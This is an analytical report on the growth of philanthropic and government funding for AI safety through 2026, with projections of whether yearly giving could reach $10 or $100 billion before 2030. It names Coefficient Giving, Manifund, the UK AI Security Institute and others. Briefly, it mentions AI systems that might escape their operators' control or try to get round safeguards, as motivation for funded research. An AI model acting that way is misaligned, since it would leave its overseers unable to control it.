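# Philanthropic and non-profit funding for AI safety: its growth, and how large it could become before 2030

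## What counts as AI safety funding, and what would be a very large sum

AI safety is the work of preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). People in the field worry that someone could use an AI system to create a pathogen or attack computer networks, and that AI systems could escape their operators' control. AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic employ safety teams. Non-profit research groups, universities and think tanks work on the same problems, and much of their money comes from wealthy donors and their foundations.

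Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety, and its grants show roughly what the field's money pays for. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes many of them. Percy Liang at Stanford University used a grant to create Cybench, a set of hacking tests that evaluators now run on leading models before release. Epoch AI publishes data on computing power and trends in AI models. Redwood Research works on safeguards designed to hold even if a model tries to get round them, and the think tank RAND studies how thieves might steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. Other grants pay for field-building, meaning training, fellowships, events and career support that bring people into the work. BlueDot Impact, for example, has put more than 4,500 people through online courses.

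Few customers would pay for most of this. Coefficient Giving notes that there is often little commercial incentive to produce public data on AI models. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that companies will probably do less exploratory safety research than society needs, because a company that develops a new safety technique bears the whole cost up front while much of the benefit goes to others who learn from the result. This is an inference from how research markets usually behave, not a measurement of the shortfall. It also applies less well to the many projects that only refine known techniques, since a company can more easily recover their costs through a better product. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg opinion column, roughly estimated staffing at the AI companies and concluded that their safety specialists might all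 fit on one transatlantic flight.

It also matters who the donors are, especially in policy. A group that argues for regulating AI companies loses credibility if those companies pay its salaries. Coefficient Giving observes that European policy groups do better with identifiably European donors, and right-of-centre groups with right-of-centre donors.

### From donor to project

Large donors seldom pick projects themselves. Many put their money into a foundation, a charity that holds a donor's wealth and gives it to other organisations. A grantmaker, which can be an organisation or a person who works for one, chooses which projects receive a donor's money. For example, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna have a foundation called Good Ventures and rely on Coefficient Giving as their grantmaker.

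A donor-advised fund, which Fortune (2026) describes as a charitable investment account, does a similar job with less paperwork. The donor gives the money away irrevocably and takes the tax deduction at once, but can wait years before passing it on to a working charity. Money in such an account has therefore been donated but may not yet have paid for any work.

Some funders use regranting, in which they give several trusted people a budget each to grant on their own judgement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, makes its fast grants this way. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of funders published by the online grant platform Manifund, around 40 people each hold roughly $400,000 to $500,000, or about $20 million in total.

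The payout rate of a pool of wealth is the share that its holders give away each year. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that about $370 billion in charitable assets could fund $37–100 billion of spending a year, a payout rate of 10–27%. Her figures cover giving to all causes, and AI safety would get some part of it.

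News reports of large gifts often don't distinguish between pledges, commitments and disbursements. A pledge is money that a donor has promised, a commitment is money that a funder has approved for a named recipient, and a disbursement is money that the funder has paid. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the company's listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, pointed out that the founders can withdraw the pledge.

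The amounts a funder pledges, approves and pays out can differ widely. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, has pledged $25 billion. By late September 2026 it had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements and paid out nearly $200 million, according to figures that Manifund takes from the trade publication Inside Philanthropy. Recipients had therefore received less than 1% of the pledge, counting grants from all of the foundation's programmes, most of which have little to do with AI safety.

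Grants that run for several years cause a less obvious version of the same problem. In 2025 Coefficient Giving made BlueDot a three-year grant of $25.6 million. A tally of commitments would include the whole amount in 2025, while a tally of payments would include about $8.5 million a year. The OECD asks for both figures when it surveys foundations for its international statistics. If a foundation reports only commitments, the OECD estimates the yearly payments from the length of the project.

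Funders' totals can overlap. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, made 28 grants worth $2.77 million through Manifund's platform in the first ten months of 2026. That money belongs both in the fund's total for the year and in Manifund's total of $7.05 million for the same ten months, so adding the two counts it twice. Manifund warns of such overlaps in its table of funders but thinks they are too small to change the overall picture. That seems right for the field as a whole, because Coefficient Giving outweighs everyone else in the table. But the effect is large for a small intermediary like Manifund, since nearly two-fifths of the money that went through it would also appear under another funder's name.

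### What the total includes

One funder can have several defensible totals for the same year. Coefficient Giving's public database shows $324 million of grants in 2025 from its main AI fund, while Coefficient said it committed $351 million that year to technical AI safety, security and field-building. Manifund also counts a second Coefficient fund, for global catastrophic risks more broadly, and gets $409 million, about a quarter more than the lowest figure. The database omits some grants, including one of $160 million that Coefficient announced in July 2026, so a count from public records can be too low.

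The narrowest definition of AI safety funding covers only technical research, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, developing ways to control them, and studying their inner workings. Most funders also count policy work and field-building. It makes sense to include them, because researchers have to be recruited and trained, and governments have to act on what they find.

Biological defence is harder to classify, because better detection of new pathogens would protect people against both natural epidemics and those designed with AI. BlueDot makes grants for both AI safety and biosecurity, and the OpenAI Foundation's "AI resilience" programme covers biological defence, cyber defence, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. The foundation's $25 billion pledge is broader still. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as funding causes that include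 technical solutions for AI resilience, and the foundation also funds research on curing diseases. Counting the whole pledge as AI safety funding would make every other donor's contribution look small.

Figures for AI safety funding sometimes include money for other causes. Manifund lists $100 million for 2026 beside Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, but Macroscopic plans to give at most that much across all its areas, which include animal welfare.

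Including government money changes the total more than any of this. *A genealogy of AI safety*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023. If so, adding it to philanthropic gifts would have more than doubled the total. The same analysis finds about $268 million of venture capital in safety start-ups, whose investors expect a return. Companies' internal spending on safety is harder to estimate, because an engineer who makes a model more reliable serves both safety and sales.

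Investments by charities make it even harder to define AI safety funding. Coefficient Giving now invests in some for-profit AI and biosecurity companies and by default donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial stake in companies its policy grants might affect. One could count the same dollar both as AI safety spending and as a gift to fight malaria.

The most useful total for judging what donors might do covers gifts for research, policy work and training aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced AI. It excludes government budgets and company payrolls, which are counted separately.

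### One, ten and a hundred billion dollars

Three yardsticks for AI safety giving in any year before 2030 are $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion. For comparison, gifts of every kind to American charities totaled $617.20 billion in 2025 (Giving USA, *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025*, 2026). Climate philanthropy is a closer comparison because it also funds research and advocacy to reduce a global risk. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that foundations and individuals gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion to limit climate change in 2024, about 2.1% of giving worldwide.

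| AI safety gifts in one year | Share of US giving in 2025 | Compared with climate philanthropy in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.16% | 5–9% |
| $10 billion | 1.6% | 54–85% |
| $100 billion | 16% | 5 to 9 times as much |

The smallest sum is already within reach, because Coefficient Giving alone is allocating about $1 billion in 2026 to catastrophic risks, a category that includes more than AI.

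At $10 billion, AI safety funding would come close to climate philanthropy, which has recently been many times larger. Coefficient Giving estimated that climate funding of roughly $9–15 billion in 2023 was about 20 times what AI safety received from donors in 2024, which implies $450–750 million for AI safety. *About me and Manifund*, an undated essay, put the ratio at about 100, with climate at $10 billion a year. The climate figures are similar, so the ratios differ mostly because the estimates of AI safety funding do. Climate totals also depend on scope. Hilborn's *Climate Giving Surges 20% in 2023, Outpaces Growth in Global Philanthropy* (2025) gives ClimateWorks' full range for 2023 as $9.3–15.8 billion, while ClimateWorks' *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* gives only $6 billion for 2024, apparently because it leaves out individual donors.

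Foundations' climate funding slightly more than doubled in the four years from 2020 to 2024. AI safety funding would have to more than double every year to grow from $1 billion in 2026 to $10 billion in 2029, and increase nearly fivefold every year to reach $100 billion by then.

The last sum, a hundred billion dollars, is much larger than the others. Americans gave $99.5 billion to human services charities in 2025 and $92 billion to education, and all American foundations together gave $117 billion. Comparing the sum with total US giving makes it look slightly more attainable than it is, because the total counts some money twice, first when a donor gives it to a foundation and again when the foundation grants it. Gifts to foundations came to $79 billion in 2025. A hundred billion dollars is also the top of Ransohoff's range for the new AI wealth, and her range covers all causes.

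The number looks less outlandish next to spending on AI itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites pledges of $500 billion over four years, an average of $125 billion a year, for OpenAI's data-centre project, Stargate.

There is at least one forecast for the largest sum. On Manifold (a different organisation from Manifund), people bet play money on future events, so the price of a "yes" works as a rough probability. On 13 September 2025, the probability on Manifold's *Will non-profit funding for AI safety reach 100 billion US dollars* was 38% for this happening in a year before 2030.

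That number deserves very little weight, because the market apparently had only five traders. The page showed 562 units of play money, about half of the 1,000 that the site offers newcomers. In a market that small, one person can set the price, and nobody gains much by correcting it. The price also dates from more than a year before Anthropic's listing.

The rules are also loose. The question's author decides the outcome from whichever estimates they find most credible, with no definition of AI safety, and a panel of moderators can overrule the author only if its estimate differs from the author's by more than a factor of ten. If the author settled on $100 billion and the moderators on $15 billion, the answer would still be yes.

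In November 2024, traders on the same site gave a 29% chance that a project of more than $10 billion on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend) would start work before 2030. This forecast appeared among the related questions listed with Manifold's *Will a very large-scale AI alignment project be funded before 2025?* It does not strictly contradict the 38%, since $100 billion could in principle go to thousands of small projects, but it is hard to see why a year of gifts ten times as large should be more likely.

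## How yearly funding grew up to 2026

In 2017 the AI safety field spent about $9 million, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes effective altruism (working out how to do the most good with one's money and time). In 2026 Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than $1 billion. Nobody has published a consistent series for the years between, so tracing the growth means combining several counts with different scopes.

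### From 2015 to 2023

Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, started funding AI safety in 2015. Berger and Oehlsen's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* describes a field with few obvious things to fund. Open Philanthropy could not tell, for example, whether tighter regulation would make a catastrophe less likely, or more likely by favouring countries with weaker safety standards. So it gave money to academics, new research institutions and training programmes, and let them choose their own approaches. Some grants were small. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), MATS, now one of the main training programmes for AI safety researchers, got its first $250,000 in 2019, when a few students ran it as a side project.

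Other early gifts were much larger. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz gave $1 million to the non-profit Future of Life Institute about a decade ago and $30 million to OpenAI's non-profit in 2017, according to *Change agents*, Forbes India's profile of the couple. The OpenAI gift is more than three times the estimate for the whole field in that year. Both numbers can be right only if the estimate left out OpenAI or spread the gift over later years.

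The estimates for the next few years are rough. The careers charity 80,000 Hours calculated that effective altruists spent about $40 million on AI safety in 2019. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put 2020 spending on reducing AI risk at between $10 million and $50 million. By his estimate, spending could have barely grown since 2017 or grown more than fivefold.

In 2021 the Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency valued at $665 million, which most counts leave out. There is some reason for this, since Manifund reports that the institute's list of grants for 2025 has only eight entries, worth $7.08 million. Counting the gift would add an enormous spike in 2021 that probably didn't occur in grants to working projects.

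For 2023 one can add up the main funds. Open Philanthropy gave about $46 million to AI safety, the Survival and Flourishing Fund about $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, about $4 million. That comes to roughly $80 million. (The FTX Future Fund was another large funder for a few months in 2022, until the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt.)

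From 2024 onwards, Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) is a better source, though it covers only one funder. It gives three years of totals with the same scope.

| Year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $9 million | Spending by the whole field |
| 2019 | $40 million | Spending by effective altruists |
| 2020 | $10–50 million | Spending to reduce AI risk |
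| 2023 | $80 million | Grants from three main funds |
| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical safety, security and field-building |
| 2025 | $351 million | The same |
| 2026 | More than $1 billion (expected) | The same |

### Coefficient Giving since 2024

Coefficient's commitments doubled in 2025 and should nearly triple in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. That is also more than the total for 2017 to 2023 or 2024, when an outside count of its database found about $336 million of AI safety grants.

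Funding for technical research grew fastest in 2025. Coefficient Giving reports that it rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million, across more than 200 grants. If those sums are part of the larger totals, funding for the rest (security and field-building) rose about 60%, from about $122 million to $194 million.

Individual grants have become much bigger in 2026. Coefficient made most of its grants above $20 million for catastrophic risks in that year. The largest, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by the researcher Geoffrey Irving. Epoch AI got $68 million over three years, more than double what it had received in the previous four. Coefficient's grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which had already won a grant of $36.6 million in November 2025, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting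 on the AI IPOs* (2026).

The new Redwood and Epoch grants add about $138 million to the 2026 total, but much of this money will arrive later, as with BlueDot's three-year grant. If Coefficient pays the grants in equal instalments, the two groups will receive about $58 million a year.

The $1 billion itself is also in some doubt. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said in early September that it was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes, as TNW reported. About half of that is a one-off allocation to global health charities recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell. The other half would have to cover AI safety, farm animal welfare, economic growth and biosecurity, and biosecurity had already received more than $150 million. So AI safety cannot also get more than $1 billion, at least if both figures are counted the same way. A change of plan is unlikely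 to explain the discrepancy, because the interview and the announcement of the $1 billion appeared within about a week of each other. Berger may have meant money paid out, or may just have been rounding.

Manifund describes the $1 billion as funding for catastrophic risks in general. If that is right and some of the money goes to biosecurity, AI safety would get closer to $850 million.

Public records are still too incomplete to settle this. By mid-October, Coefficient's two public lists that cover AI showed $287 million of grants for 2026. Manifund found that the lists omitted the grants to Resolution and Redwood, and another of $10 million for an institute set up by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman. Those grants bring the total that an outsider can trace to about $527 million, roughly half of what Coefficient expects for the year. Much of the rest may not have been published yet, because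 the lists contain less than Coefficient says it committed in August.

### Why figures for the same year disagree

Funding totals for 2024 differ by a factor of six. Most of the difference comes from whether they include policy work and field-building, and whether they rely on the public database.

| Year | Total | Who counted | Includes policy grants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28 million | *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, from the database | No |
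| 2024 | $46 million | Coefficient Giving, technical research only | No |
| 2024 | About $64 million | Another outside count of the database | Unclear |
| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving, all commitments in its stated scope | Apparently not |
| 2025 | $351 million | Coefficient Giving, same scope | Apparently not |
| 2025 | $409 million | Manifund, from two public lists | Yes |

The lowest figure, $28 million, comes from someone who spent a few hours going through the database and sorted most grants by their names alone, apparently before 2024 was over. Coefficient's own total for technical research was higher, at $46 million in the chief executive's letter and "roughly $50 million" in an earlier review, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025). In both the outside count and Berger's review, much of the money went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what AI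 models can do. They made up 68% of the outside count, or about $19 million. Berger reports spending roughly $25 million on benchmarks for AI agents, about half of his total.

The difference between $64 million and $168 million is probably mostly field-building. The $64 million count was meant to cover research on risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy funded field-building through a separate programme for global catastrophic risks, so a count of AI research grants could easily miss it. It is harder to tell whether the count includes policy work, because general-support grants often pay for both research and policy.

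The outside counts, which use the same database in both years, show that Open Philanthropy's giving rose by about 40% from 2023 to 2024. Comparing the $46 million for 2023 with the $168 million for 2024 would make it look as if its giving had nearly quadrupled.

The two main totals for 2025 are closer, but they include different things. Most of Manifund's $409 million comes from Coefficient's main AI fund. Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund*, a directory entry for grant applicants, lists governance and policy among that fund's areas, so Manifund's total includes policy grants. Coefficient describes its $351 million as covering "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", with no mention of policy.

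If Coefficient did leave policy out, it gave more than $351 million to AI safety in 2025, and the database is missing more than it seems to be. The wording isn't conclusive, though. The same announcement cites the Epoch AI grant as an example of Coefficient's growth, and one of the two people who recommended that grant was Luke Muehlhauser, whom Berger and Oehlsen describe as the director of AI governance and policy. Coefficient may be using "fieldbuilding" broadly enough to include groups like Epoch.

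The database also generally omits money from donors other than Good Ventures, as Berger explained in 2025. Across all causes, those donors supplied about 15% of the money that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024 and about a fifth in 2025. The database's totals for past years can change too. In the second half of September 2026, the 2025 total for the catastrophic-risk fund fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because Coefficient redated or recategorized some grants.

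Coefficient's own series of $168 million, $351 million and $1 billion is the best available measure of growth, because one organisation applied one definition throughout. The $409 million figure is better as a total that includes policy, although some of that money went to work on other risks.

### The other private funders

Several of the smaller funders are growing just as fast. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds. The Astralis Foundation, based in Britain and Sweden, pools money from more than a dozen donors and accepts none from major AI companies or their employees. Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, gives mostly to academics. Lightcone Commons, which opened in July 2026, lets several donors share a panel of evaluators. In September 2026 the German technology investor Jan Beckers launched the GTR AI Safety Fund with €50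 million to spend over three to seven years.

Manifund lists how much these funders gave to AI safety in 2025 and how much it expects them to give in 2026. The 2025 figures are mostly recorded grants, while the 2026 figures are mostly targets and estimates.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | Its own expectation |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | **Manifund's estimate** |
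| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Its own upper limit, for all causes |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100m | Target for money "mobilized" |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Grants recommended, for all causes |
| Lightcone Commons | – | $45m | Its own expectation for one round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m (estimate) | $40m | Private communication to Manifund |
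| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | Negligible | $11m | Projected from ten months |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | $10m | Estimate from a multi-year commitment |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Projected from ten months |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2m | $4m | Estimate from money left at closure |
| **Sum, before removing overlaps** | **$566m** | **$1,852m** | |

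The least well-supported large entry is the $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation. Manifund extrapolated it from a June 2026 statement that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million of AI resilience grants, with more to come. By November the foundation had not published a list of those grants, and not all of the programme counts as AI safety.

The Astralis figure is probably too high as well. In an August 2026 job advertisement, Astralis said it planned to mobilise about $100 million by the end of the year and gave $100 million in grants as its goal for 2027. If it expects to reach that level of grants only in 2027, "mobilise" must mean something closer to "raise".

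The estimate for Longview could be too high or too low. Longview no longer publishes the $200 million target and says only that 2026 will be "substantially bigger" than 2025, when it directed over $75 million to all its causes. But its website listed its total giving to AI risk as $89 million at the end of 2025 and $266 million in June 2026. That suggests very large giving in the first half of 2026, unless the first number was out of date.

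Manifund's own grants database puts the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund's 2026 giving at $25 million, below the $40 million in the table. The fund says it has raised more than $30 million since 2023, so it would need new money to give $40 million in a single year.

Some of the smaller figures are much more certain. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has published its main round for 2026, which totals $63.13 million across 115 grants. Jaan Tallinn is providing $34.10 million and Moskovitz, who joined as a second donor this year, $29.03 million. Not all of it is for AI, but about 86% of the fund's money went to AI work in 2025. BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 grants by November, nearly all of them in 2026 and for either AI safety or biosecurity. Of these, 1,181 were "rapid grants" averaging about $3,000, and the other 95 went to people changing careers, who received about $59,000 each.

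### How far to trust the 2025 and 2026 sums

Manifund's rows add up to about $0.57 billion for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, more than three times as much. Coefficient accounts for nearly half of the increase, but its share of the total falls from 72% to 54%.

Double counting could inflate the 2026 sum by about $50 million, or less than 3%. The largest possible overlap is Moskovitz's money in the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, about $34 million, which Coefficient may also include in its own total. BlueDot's $11 million could all have come from Coefficient. The Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into Lightcone Commons, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund made some of its grants through Manifund.

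The soft estimates could change the sum much more. The entries for the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis add up to $650 million. If all four are twice as high as they should be, correcting them and subtracting the $50 million of overlaps leaves about $1.5 billion. If Coefficient also commits nothing beyond the $527 million that outsiders can already trace, the total is still about $1 billion. So funders have very probably committed $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, on a fairly broad definition, but they have probably not paid out that much.

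In 2024, Coefficient committed $168 million to AI safety, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $41 million, Longview directed less than $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund gave $5–6 million, for a total of at most about $245 million. Coefficient's earlier comparison with climate philanthropy implied that donors gave $450–750 million that year. That range is too high unless other donors gave roughly as much as these four combined.

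A higher starting point makes $10 billion or $100 billion a year a little easier to reach. From $1.85 billion in 2026, giving would have to grow by about 75% a year to reach $10 billion in 2029, and almost quadruple every year to reach $100 billion. Growth from 2025 to 2026 was fast enough to reach $10 billion on that schedule, but not quite fast enough to reach $100 billion.

### Funds that shrank or closed

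The Long-Term Future Fund gave $5–6 million a year until 2024, usually in 100 to 200 grants. In 2025 it made 20 grants worth $1.2 million, and EA Funds, which ran it, closed it in August 2026. The outgoing managers attributed the closure partly to institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and policy-related work. They left about $2.8 million for existing applicants and longtermist projects, and $0.9 million to start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, which had published no grants by November.

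Its decline has probably not left individuals short of money overall, because BlueDot started making many small grants at about the same time. Coefficient also transferred its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot. But applicants whom BlueDot turns down now have one fewer place to apply.

Other money never arrived or is running out. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced that it would give $20 million a year to AI safety. Manifund found no sign that this had happened, and the plan is no longer on the foundation's website. The AI Safety Fund of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gave out most of its roughly $10 million in 2024 and 2025 and seems to be winding down. Longview is closing one of its funds, the Emerging Challenges Fund, and the Future of Life Institute has paused its PhD fellowships. These amounts are small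 compared with the growth elsewhere, but the Navigation Fund shows that announced plans, which make up much of the 2026 column, may not be carried out.

Recent surprises have mostly been upward, though. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected its main round to distribute $14–28 million but recommended more than twice the top of that range. Lightcone Commons expected $15–25 million for its first round and now expects about $45 million.

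### Why funders are giving more

Coefficient attributes its growth mainly to timing. Many experts now think that transformative AI, meaning systems that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, could arrive within a few years. In the September 2026 announcement, the head of Coefficient's AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking writes that she also expects it sooner than she used to, because of better models, AI agents that write code, AI companies' revenue and her daily use of the technology. If the dangerous period could begin before 2030, money kept for the 2030s may come too late to help. In March 2025 Berger still called it an open question whether Good Ventures should spend significantly faster. A year later he wrote that it was eager to do so.

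Coefficient bases its case only partly on these forecasts, because it thinks most of the work would be worth doing even if transformative AI took much longer.

Funders also have better projects to choose from. Berger concluded that Open Philanthropy had spent too slowly on technical safety in 2024. It had struggled to hire senior staff, and disappointing results from earlier grants had made it cautious for too long. In early 2025 its staff decided that this caution was out of date, because more capable models let researchers run experiments on problems they had studied mostly in theory. The main shortages were now money and people rather than useful lines of research. Open Philanthropy issued an open call for technical proposals, with at least $40 million available, which helped raise its technical safety funding that year to $157 million.

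Earlier grantees had also grown. MATS had five fellows in its first cohort and now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 each. It reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Funders can give far more to a field with dozens of established organisations than to one made up of student projects.

Some of the extra money goes to higher costs rather than more work. Coefficient encourages its grantees to budget for more computing power and for salaries high enough to attract top talent. Higher pay may bring in people who would otherwise join AI companies, but it also makes existing staff more expensive, so tripling grants will produce less than three times as much research.

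In March 2026 the chief executive of Coefficient, the biggest funder in the field, warned in a letter that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because creating new organisations takes so much staff time for each dollar spent. Six months later Coefficient expected to nearly triple it, having sped up its approvals and made much larger grants.

The third reason is that Coefficient Giving expects an influx of money from new donors and wants organisations to be ready to use it, though it doesn't know how much will come or when. It argues that money today is worth more to organisations than money in two years, because they need time to hire and plan. This is reasonable but risky, because Redwood's two-year grant and Epoch's three-year grant will run out in about 2028 and 2029. If the new donors haven't appeared by then, Coefficient will have to keep funding much larger organisations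 or let them shrink.

AI safety grants have also increased because Tuna and Moskovitz want to give away the vast majority of their wealth, which keeps growing. Forbes India put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion and the assets of the couple's foundation at about another $10 billion, after they had given away more than $4 billion. Coefficient is also spending much more on global health and farm animal welfare this year, so some of the increase in AI safety grants would probably have happened even if nobody's forecasts had changed.

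Donors other than Good Ventures gave more than $200 million through Coefficient in 2025, over twice as much as in 2024. These totals cover all causes, not just AI safety. Most of the other large funders in the 2026 table have worked on AI safety for years. The OpenAI Foundation is the only clear newcomer among them.

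## Money from governments and companies

Governments now seem to spend much less on AI safety than private donors. The British and American institutes that test advanced AI models, together with one new American grant programme, cost about $100 million in 2026, while donors probably committed at least $1 billion. *A genealogy of AI safety* found that government funding had overtaken philanthropy around 2023, so either philanthropy has since moved back ahead or that analysis used a broader definition of government funding. Companies also support outside researchers, although the largest of these gifts is computing time.

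### The British and American institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most powerful AI models before release and researches ways to make them safer. The science ministry, DSIT (2025), set aside £66 million for it in 2025/26 and planned £60 million (about $80 million) for each of the following four years. DSIT described this as money to maintain current operations, but inflation would have slowly reduced its value.

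The government changed the plan within a year, announcing another £120 million for the institute in October 2026 ($161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). The announcement, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), does not specify which years the money covers. If the institute receives it in equal parts over the three financial years from April 2027, its budget will rise to £100 million a year (about $134 million).

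The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work with far less money. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the British institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. At October's exchange rate, the British institute's funding is closer to eight times CAISI's.

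The British institute spends most of its money in-house. It has recruited more than 100 technical staff and also pays for computing. Its two main grant programmes for outsiders are the £5 million Challenge Fund and the much larger Alignment Project. The Challenge Fund offered up to £200,000 per project, according to DSIT's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. OpenAI put £5.6 million into the Alignment Project, so the institute's own contribution to the two programmes can't be more than about £26 million, roughly a fifth of its combined budget for 2025/26 and 2026/27. Its contribution is probably much lower, because the Alignment Project has 14 other backers.

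### Public grants for outside researchers

The Alignment Project started in July 2025 with £15 million and grew as OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined. According to the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million (about $36 million) to more than 60 projects, in grants of between £50,000 and £1 million. The average grant was about £450,000. Grantees could also get computing time and advice from the institute's researchers.

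The process was fairly quick for a government programme. Applications closed on 10 September 2025, and the AI Security Institute's *How to apply* listed the first decisions for a week later. Ministers announced the awards on 20 February 2026, a little over five months after the deadline.

When the Alignment Project launched, its budget looked large compared with private funding for the same kind of work. Transformer calculated in *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* that Coefficient Giving, the publication's main funder, had spent only about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. But on a broader definition, Coefficient's technical funding reached $157 million in 2025, more than four times the total the Alignment Project awarded in its first round.

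It is unclear when researchers can apply again. When the UK government announced the first awards in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, it said a second round would open in summer 2026. The project now says on its website that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the AI Security Institute expects to offer other academic grants. A university group that hired people with a first-round grant therefore can't count on a second one.

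Only part of the £27 million is public money. The backers include the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, but also Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. The philanthropic totals for the last two already include whatever they gave. Manifund notes that the project publishes no breakdown by funder, so an outsider can't subtract the overlap.

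Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) also funds AI safety, as part of its high-risk research in many fields. DSIT plans to raise ARIA's budget from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30, by far the steepest increase for any public body that funds AI safety in Britain. The plan does not break the budget down by subject, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase could go to safety.

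The main new American programme is AI Forge, which the military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) run in close collaboration with CAISI. It covers interpretability (studying a model's inner workings), control, and robustness against attack. DARPA (2026) argues that companies underfund these problems because they have no immediate commercial payoff, which is much the same reason philanthropists give for their grants.

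AI Forge has strict rules about who can apply. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the programme's website, lists the main ones:

- Only US universities and military academies can lead a project, and each can submit one proposal per call.
- The lead researcher must be a US citizen or permanent resident and spend at least 20% of their time on the project.
- Foreign team members, including permanent residents, need approval before they can take part in the pitch stage.
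- An award lasts 12 months. In the first call it could be worth at most $1.5 million, with computing costs counted separately.

An independent group like Redwood Research could at most join as a university's partner. Twelve months is also short for academic work. It is long enough to employ a postdoctoral researcher but covers only a fraction of a PhD.

The total is small as well. When DARPA first asked universities for information, it described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more and expected to make "several" awards a year. Ten awards at the first call's limit of $1.5 million each would total $15 million. By August 2026 the website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects, and proposals for the second call were due on 6 November. The programme plans a new call about every six months.

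### Budget cycles and politics

The UK's 2025 Spending Review gave the AI Security Institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, and DSIT divided it equally over four years. The multi-year budget makes it easier for the institute to hire, but the institute can only grow if the Treasury adds money or DSIT takes it from something else. DSIT says it will shift funds between years and programmes when projects run late or underperform, so the published figures are only a guide.

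The US Congress sets spending every year, often late. It had passed no regular spending bills for fiscal 2027 when the year began on 1 October 2026. A temporary law funds military construction until 11 December, largely at 2026 levels, according to The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026), which cites an analysis by Congress's research service. If the law treats CAISI the same way, the centre is still getting about $10 million a year, despite wide agreement that it needs more.

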